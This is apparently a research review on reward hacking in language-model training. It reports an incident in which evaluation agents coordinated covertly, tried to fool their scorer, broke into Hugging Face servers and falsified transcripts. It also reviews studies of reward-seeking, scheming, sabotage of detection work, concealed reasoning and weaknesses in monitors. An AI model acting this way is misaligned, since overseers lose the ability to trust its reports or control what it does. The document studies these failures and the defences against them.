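In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to pass a test. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known vulnerability. The agent has to exploit the vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) notes that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Some of these may be impossible.

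The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. But they shared a server for installing software packages, and on July 8 some began leaving each other messages there in folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

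Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read the transcript and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they did not simply submit it. Hundreds of agents then worked on fooling the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents took part. They used login credentials that others had exposed online and exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained such falsifications, all small.

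The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop an agent looking for the scorer's code.

All this happened in an evaluation, which measures a model without updating it, so the incident shows what trained models did under those conditions but not which update, if any, taught them to do it. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the instructions and software used in its products could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer in this test.

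OpenAI's review of earlier training runs gives more direct evidence about learning. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a flaw that let it copy the original library, and the copy earned a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI reports that cheating increased over the runs that contributed to the incident, and that agents probed infrastructure more over part of one run.

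This would be expected from the policy gradient when exploits earn rewards. However, more capable models are also better at finding exploits, so a rising rate does not establish the cause. Repeating the training without the exploitable tasks would test this directly. Wijk and colleagues could not check OpenAI's account because the training runs were outside the scope of their investigation. METR has since asked for investigations that try to trace such behavior to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

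### Staying close to the starting model

The oldest defense is to limit how far training can move the policy, with a KL penalty or by stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty was equivalent to early stopping, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They warn that this may depend on their settings, and Lambert writes that a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given distance. The penalty also helped in the Flow-GRPO image experiments, where it preserved image quality at the same benchmark score.

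A KL penalty prevents exploits from crowding out honest solutions but doesn't remove them. It applies to both in the same way, so at the optimum of the penalized objective, equally rewarded responses keep their original proportions. If the starting model solves a task 10% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, one in eleven rewarded responses is a cheat at the optimum, whatever the strength of the penalty.

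Early stopping requires a trustworthy measure of quality, because the reward does not show when to stop. Training may also have to stop very early. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward was rising and the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01.

### Better scores and repaired tasks

Developers can also average several reward models, so that a response gains less from exploiting an error in only one of them. If the models' errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging m models leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/m of that variance. With ρ = 0.5, five models leave 60%, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments consistent with this calculation. Ensembles held up better when their members came from separate pretraining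 runs than when they shared one and differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because every member shared some failures.

Another option is to retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses, which corrects errors that the policy has begun to exploit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimization shrank with each round, but improvements began to level off after three.

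For checks, the equivalent is to repair the task or its environment. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the exploits it has seen, but that faults in tasks and infrastructure are hard to avoid at the scale of its training. A repair also blocks only the exploits that someone has noticed. On July 5 and 6, after agents had taken over the package server, OpenAI removed shared credentials and blocked the vulnerable paths. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day. Making tests read-only has the same limit. In ImpossibleBench, it stopped models from editing the tests but not from writing code that recognized them.

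Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero in ImpossibleBench, but models then solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer learn from failed tests. A compromise is to show some tests and hide others, as SpecBench does. Some hidden tests reveal more than others. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests detected little that a language model reading the code had not already caught, at least in clear cases. SpecBench's hidden tests revealed more, probably because they combined features instead of repeating the visible tests with new inputs. Once hidden test results feed into the reward, training favors whatever happens to pass those tests, even though the policy never reads them.

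### Monitoring and pausing training runs

The remaining defense is to look for exploits during training and remove their rewards. Language models can do much of the monitoring, but they miss some exploits. In ImpossibleBench, model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large programs. If a monitor's verdict lowers the reward, the monitor becomes part of the score, and training favors the cheats it misses. For the same reason, penalizing a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning can teach it to conceal its intentions. That would destroy useful evidence, since OpenAI found that its models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer.

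Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity if they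 can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The system covers all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and adds an estimated 20% to the inference computation it monitors.

The strictest security rules apply to work on Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might reach a critical level of cyber capability. When OpenAI announced these rules, some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new standards, but many workloads were still paused until OpenAI could upgrade their environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. According to Help Net Security, the upgrades added significant costs and delays to the company's research.

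While the large run was on hold in August, OpenAI said it was using smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. This resembles a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Small runs are weak evidence because a larger run can move the policy further from its starting point and produce a model that finds exploits the smaller ones missed. A convincing case would also have to show that the environment keeps the model contained even if it learns to cheat.

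## Do models learn to seek reward, and does learned cheating spread?

An agent that edits a test file may have learned only that editing test files works. It may also have learned the more general strategy of reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because it expects its grader to reward them. If the test files become read-only, a model that learned only to edit them fails, while a reward-seeking model looks for another way to raise its score. A reward-seeking model behaves well whenever its graders reward good behavior, so a high score can't distinguish it from a model that does what its developers want.

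### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Two essays from 2022, Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* and Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, argue that a model trained to maximize reward does not necessarily want reward. Both point out that the reward only scales each update, by multiplying the gradient of the response's log-probability. The reward is never part of the model's input, and it arrives after the response is finished. Ringer objects to the phrase "get reward" because it suggests an animal that receives a treat and comes to want more.

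On this view, reward determines which of the model's computations become stronger, but not what those computations are about. For example, a policy could in principle be a huge table with a good response to every training prompt, and it would earn the maximum reward without representing reward.

Although the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply reward-seeking, training might still tend to produce it, as Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She considered a very capable model trained on human feedback across many kinds of task. Human raters make mistakes, and a model that predicts what they will approve of can get more reward by exploiting those mistakes. If raters wrongly reject the honest answer on 2% of tasks, an honest model gets an average reward of 0.98, while a model that always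 gives the answer raters will approve gets 1.00.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two motives a model might have for seeking reward. It might value reward for its own sake, or it might have an unrelated long-term goal and seek reward so that training doesn't change that goal. Carlsmith calls the second kind of model a schemer. The two kinds can be impossible to tell apart during training.

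Turner and Cotra can both be right. An update reinforces reasoning about the grader only if the model sometimes reasons that way and scores better when it does. The extra 0.02 could equally well come from local tricks, one for each kind of mistake the raters make. So we need to know when the general strategy of reasoning about the grader scores higher than these tricks.

### Conditions for reward-seeking

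In Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, a motive persists if the actions it leads to cause training to preserve it. According to Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers*, three families of motive do about as well as possible by this standard. Fitness-seekers pursue reward or something closely tied to it, such as being deployed. Schemers pursue a later consequence of being deployed. Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together produce the same high-scoring behavior.

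Since all three score about equally well, the reward can't choose between them, and other properties have to. A single goal that applies to every task might have an advantage over a kludge because training reinforces it more often. But a schemer also needs the reasoning that reward is only a means to its real goal. That reasoning does no work during training, so it might wither and leave a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all, and describes these idealized types:

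| Type | What it pursues | How it could differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward for the current session | Would take over the reward system if it could |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | The reward credited to a single action | Might work against its own other actions if they earn separate rewards |
| Deployment influence seeker | Influence over how the deployed model behaves | Would give up reward in order to be selected |

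The first two types behave identically when there is one reward at the end of a response. They can behave differently when steps have separate rewards, and Redwood Research suggests that clipping could also make actions within a session work slightly against each other.

The differences affect how easily developers would notice the problem. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", which truthfully offer a model control of its own training in a sealed environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept and set the reward to its maximum, even if nobody ever deploys it as a result. An influence seeker would decline. A model might also decline because it doesn't believe the offer, and training against bad results on such tests could simply teach it to disbelieve them.

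*Physics of RL*, the essay that relates a habit's starting probability to the diversity of training tasks, divides the problem into quantities that one could try to measure. On a given task, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,s_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}$$

where p is the probability that the model reasons about its reward, $s_{\text{seek}}$ its average reward when it does, and $s_{\text{local}}$ its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. If each quantity has its own logit, the gradient for reward-seeking is $p(1-p)(s_{\text{seek}} - s_{\text{local}})$, and the gradient for the local skill is $(1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}(1-s_{\text{local}})$.

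Suppose the model reasons about reward 1% of the time, succeeds 60% of the time when it does, and succeeds 20% of the time otherwise. The gradient for reward-seeking is about 0.004, and the gradient for the local skill is about 0.16, or 40 times as large. The local skill therefore overtakes the reward-seeking skill before reward-seeking becomes noticeably more common, and after that training discourages reward-seeking.

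Now suppose there are 100 such tasks, each trained as much as before, and that reward-seeking carries over fully from one task to the others while local skills don't. The gradients for reward-seeking then add up to about 0.4, while each local skill still has only 0.16. Reward-seeking now takes over before the local skills catch up.

The outcome therefore depends on how often the model reasons about reward at the start, how much this helps, how quickly each skill improves and how well each transfers between tasks. The example's assumption about transfer is extreme, because arithmetic and careful reading also carry over between tasks. If ordinary skills transfer well, reward-seeking loses much of its advantage. The essay also assumes that every response either is or isn't reward-seeking and that transfers add up. It proposes checking such assumptions in small language models, where researchers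 can measure or set each quantity.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for reward-seeking by examining whether a model would act differently if it believed something else about its grader. Looking for mentions of the grader in the model's written reasoning can mislead, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, or speculate about the grader and then ignore it.

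Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly because capable models detect the test. When a prompt set the grader's preferred style against the users', GPT-5.5 recognized the setup and wrote the code that users would prefer. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning to change the model's belief about what the grader prefers. In this technique, a language model writes thousands of news articles, memos and forum posts that treat an invented fact as true, and the model under study trains on them as it would on ordinary text.

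Each comparison used two fine-tuned copies of a model. One copy was trained on documents stating that OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. There were about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, about the grader and the same amount about users. They described what the grader rewards and what users prefer but never how AI models behave, so a model couldn't just imitate behavior it had read about. Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks. If each copy uses the style its documents said the grader rewards, the model is sensitive to what it has learned about the grader.

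Setting two authorities against each other solved a problem with an earlier version of the test. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and started writing them. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too. OpenAI suggests a simpler alternative explanation, that the documents may just make comprehensions more salient.

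Højmark and colleagues measure the result as a difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

Here a is how often a feature such as comprehensions appears in code written by the copy that read that the grader wants it, and b is the same frequency for the copy that read that the other authority wants it. Zero means that the two authorities have equal influence, and a positive number means that the grader has more. Højmark and colleagues also tested a preference for single or double quotation marks and a choice between two ways of handling errors. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, the invented EU law.

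Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one authority: the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. For the version trained to please the grader, swapping the grader's and the users' preferences changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. On the three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the training did move it towards users. This is plausible, but it leaves the method only partly validated for comparing graders with users.

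### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities, before the model had any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover all pairs of authorities, all three features and both directions.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other authorities rose between the early and late checkpoints. Preferences among users, the leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and on tasks involving a broken promise. On two other sets, including the most realistic programming exercises, the increase was smaller, and it was uncertain for some pairs of authorities.

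Because quotation marks are harmless, a second experiment tested honesty instead. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that insists on honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The first two columns of numbers show how often it broke the promise, and the last converts these rates to log-odds.

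| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. It almost never did so after reading that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task completed. In one transcript from the 87% condition, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, considered what the grader would pass, and broke the promise without telling the user. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two conditions was again small early in training and large late in training.

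Differences between the documents can't easily explain the change, because every checkpoint received the same ones. A better objection is that later checkpoints might absorb the documents more thoroughly. The flat results for the other pairs of authorities are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because amplifying a near-zero preference leaves it near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and concluded that none accounted for the increase.

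The main weakness is that the trend comes from a single training run. Most of the tasks were short, and the models didn't always recall what they had read in complicated tasks. The results don't show how the released o3 behaves, because OpenAI gave it safety training after this stage.

### Models that had already learned to cheat

If the test measures a general tendency, it should give higher readings for models that have learned to hack their rewards. Redwood Research supplied two such models, which it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass the unit tests by modifying the test files. Højmark and colleagues were not involved in that training, and their documents contained nothing about editing tests.

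Both models' Python style had come to depend more on the grader's supposed preferences. Averaged over the three rival authorities, swapping the preferences on short tasks changed the rate of comprehensions by 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 15 points, up from 2. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster. Learning only to edit test files would not make a model's code style depend more on its grader's preferences, so this is good evidence that the training taught something broader.

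It is less clear that these models want reward in the sense that Turner and Cotra debated. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, which covers both of Carlsmith's motives as well as milder ones. A model may have learned that finishing a coding task means passing the check, without caring about reward anywhere else. One reply to the essay *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* takes roughly this position. Its author doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, and thinks the model wants to solve the task only in certain coding contexts. The author still concludes that reinforcement learning could make sufficiently capable models into partial fitness-seekers.

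There is also evidence from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between training environments that were easier and harder to hack, and that its unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. So at least part of the model's reward depended on that representation, which a table of memorized responses would not have.

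### The attempt to find the effect in Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), an independent researcher writing as vigji reported an informal attempt to repeat the experiment as part of a training course. The attempt used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. vigji released the code, documents, trained adapters and all test outputs, so others can check the result, which is not possible for the o3 checkpoints.

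Olmo 3 may not be a reward-seeker. The toy model doesn't imply that every training run produces one, and o3's training may have been much longer or more varied, or may have included more tasks on which reasoning about the grader helped. Even between two models that had learned to cheat in similar training, the gap differed greatly: 86 points for one and 15 for the other.

The test could also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model may just mean that the recipe doesn't suit that model. Their models often answered direct questions about the invented facts correctly but failed to use them when writing code. A smaller or less capable model may also have a less developed concept of a grader, so documents about graders might not connect to anything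 that guides its behavior.

Adapters are a less likely explanation, because Højmark and colleagues found a large effect in gpt-oss-120b, which they trained with LoRA adapters. They retrained all of the parameters only for o3. A null result would be most convincing if the same documents did produce a gap in a positive control, a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader.

Olmo 3 does become more alert to tests during reinforcement learning. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* tracked how often the model mentions that someone may be evaluating it. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with direct preference optimization and rose again with reinforcement learning. It also roughly doubled between two releases of the 32-billion-parameter model, where the only difference was about three more weeks of reinforcement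 learning. Together with vigji's result, this suggests that a model can talk more about tests without giving more weight to the grader's preferences, which is a good reason to measure what models do as well as what they say.

### Cheating that spreads to other behavior

Learned cheating could generalize into reward-seeking. A model trained to cheat on code might also become less trustworthy in general. Researchers had already found a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in supervised training, where models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

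In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating learned in reinforcement learning leads to other misaligned behavior. They started from a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on coding tests, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals, and it sometimes pretended to be aligned to hide them. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The training had not directly rewarded any of these other behaviors.

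They then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

The effect doesn't depend on Anthropic's models or training systems. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports misalignment in open models that had learned to hack their rewards. One of the most misaligned was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents. vigji found no sign that Olmo 3's normal training made it a reward-seeker, but training an Olmo model to cheat can affect its behavior elsewhere. According to a comment on the study, the researchers suspect that their models may have memorized the three available hacks, and that a greater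 variety would force a model to learn a general tendency to exploit, causing more misalignment. This matches the toy model, in which diversity favors whatever transfers between tasks.

Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a narrower pattern in August 2026. Their model misbehaved mainly in situations it interpreted as graded. This looks more like reward-seeking than a general change in character, because a broadly malicious model should cause harm whether or not anyone is scoring it, while a reward-seeking model has a reason to misbehave only when it expects misbehavior to be rewarded.

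The narrower pattern is better for ordinary users, but it can still cause harm. Many agent tasks look like graded tasks, with a goal, a set of tests and a clear way to fail. On these tasks, a model may act as though it were being graded even when its actions could damage a customer's real files.

### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented cheating from spreading to other behavior by stopping the model from learning to cheat. More varied safety training also helped. Their most surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to add a line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment on other tests was 75% to 90% lower.

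The reason is probably that when a model cheats against its instructions, the update reinforces whatever led it to disobey as well as the cheating itself. A model that has permission to cheat can do so and still be helpful.

The covariance from the flattery example can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of its attempts at a task and only those attempts earn a reward of 1. When the prompt forbids cheating, 60% of the cheating attempts and 5% of the honest ones involve an intention to deceive the developer. The covariance between reward and deceptive intention is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.05), or about 0.09, so training makes deceptive intentions more common. If the prompt instead permits cheating and the 60% falls to 5%, the covariance is zero and training no longer favors deceptive intentions, although it reinforces cheating just as strongly. Nobody can yet reliably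 measure a model's intentions, but the example shows how one sentence in a prompt could strongly affect what a model learns without changing any rewards.

With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, so the method relies on the cheating staying tied to the permission. Developers also need to know roughly what they are permitting. Højmark and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common remedies, including inoculation prompting, can leave misalignment hidden until some cue in the context triggers it, so tests without such a cue would miss it.

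### Rewarding good behavior

If bad behavior learned in one area can spread, good behavior might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model turn them into realistic conversations in 12 fields. Each conversation had its own rubric. In one, a user can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks about it. The rubric rewards a plain retraction and penalizes invented references.

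They trained one model on 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data and 5% trait data, and a second on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the other scored 0.406. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, which covered subjects including deception, reward hacking and health advice. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

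In the most informative experiment, the trait data covered only health, yet the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code and of deception in written reasoning. Conversely, a model whose trait data contained no health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations. Overlap in subject matter therefore can't explain all of the gains.

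Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that a few broad tendencies influence behavior across many situations, but their data give this limited support. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.11, although a single underlying factor explained 28% of the variation, more than would be expected by chance.

They also tried to undo the training. The trait-trained model was harder to prompt into harmful behavior, and it kept more of its good behavior after fine-tuning on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. They caution that further work must establish what caused these effects.

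### Why the studies found different kinds of spread

In the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the reward conflicted with what the developers wanted, and the model had read enough about reward hacking to recognize this. The update could therefore reinforce the model's willingness to act against its developers. In the OpenAI study, the rubrics rewarded what the developers wanted, including in situations chosen to make that behavior difficult, which made up 5% of the data. Giving the model permission to hack the reward moves the first case closer to the second, because the developers have then accepted the rewarded action.

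The starting models probably matter too. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a pretrained model that had not yet had the usual assistant training, so it had fewer established habits for new training to overcome. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 before its safety training. It is hard to predict from these experiments how much such training would have reduced the effects they found, because chat-style safety training corrected one kind of behavior but left another in place.

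The choice of tests may explain much of the rest. If a model misbehaves only when it believes it is being graded, the misbehavior will look general when every test resembles a graded task and will seem to vanish when the tests resemble casual conversation. Distinguishing this from general misbehavior requires keeping the task the same and changing only the model's belief about whether and how it is being graded, as the contrastive method does.

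Reward-seeking could also explain why Jagadeesh and colleagues found improved scores across many subjects. A reward-seeking model trained on the trait data could learn that graders reward honesty, and then behave honestly in every evaluation because it expects a grader there too. Resistance to harmful fine-tuning is some evidence against this explanation. A more direct test would give the trait-trained model documents saying that graders have stopped rewarding honesty, and see whether it stays honest. An earlier result suggests that the concern is realistic. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained models not to scheme, and according to Højmark and colleagues, the training generalized significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders.
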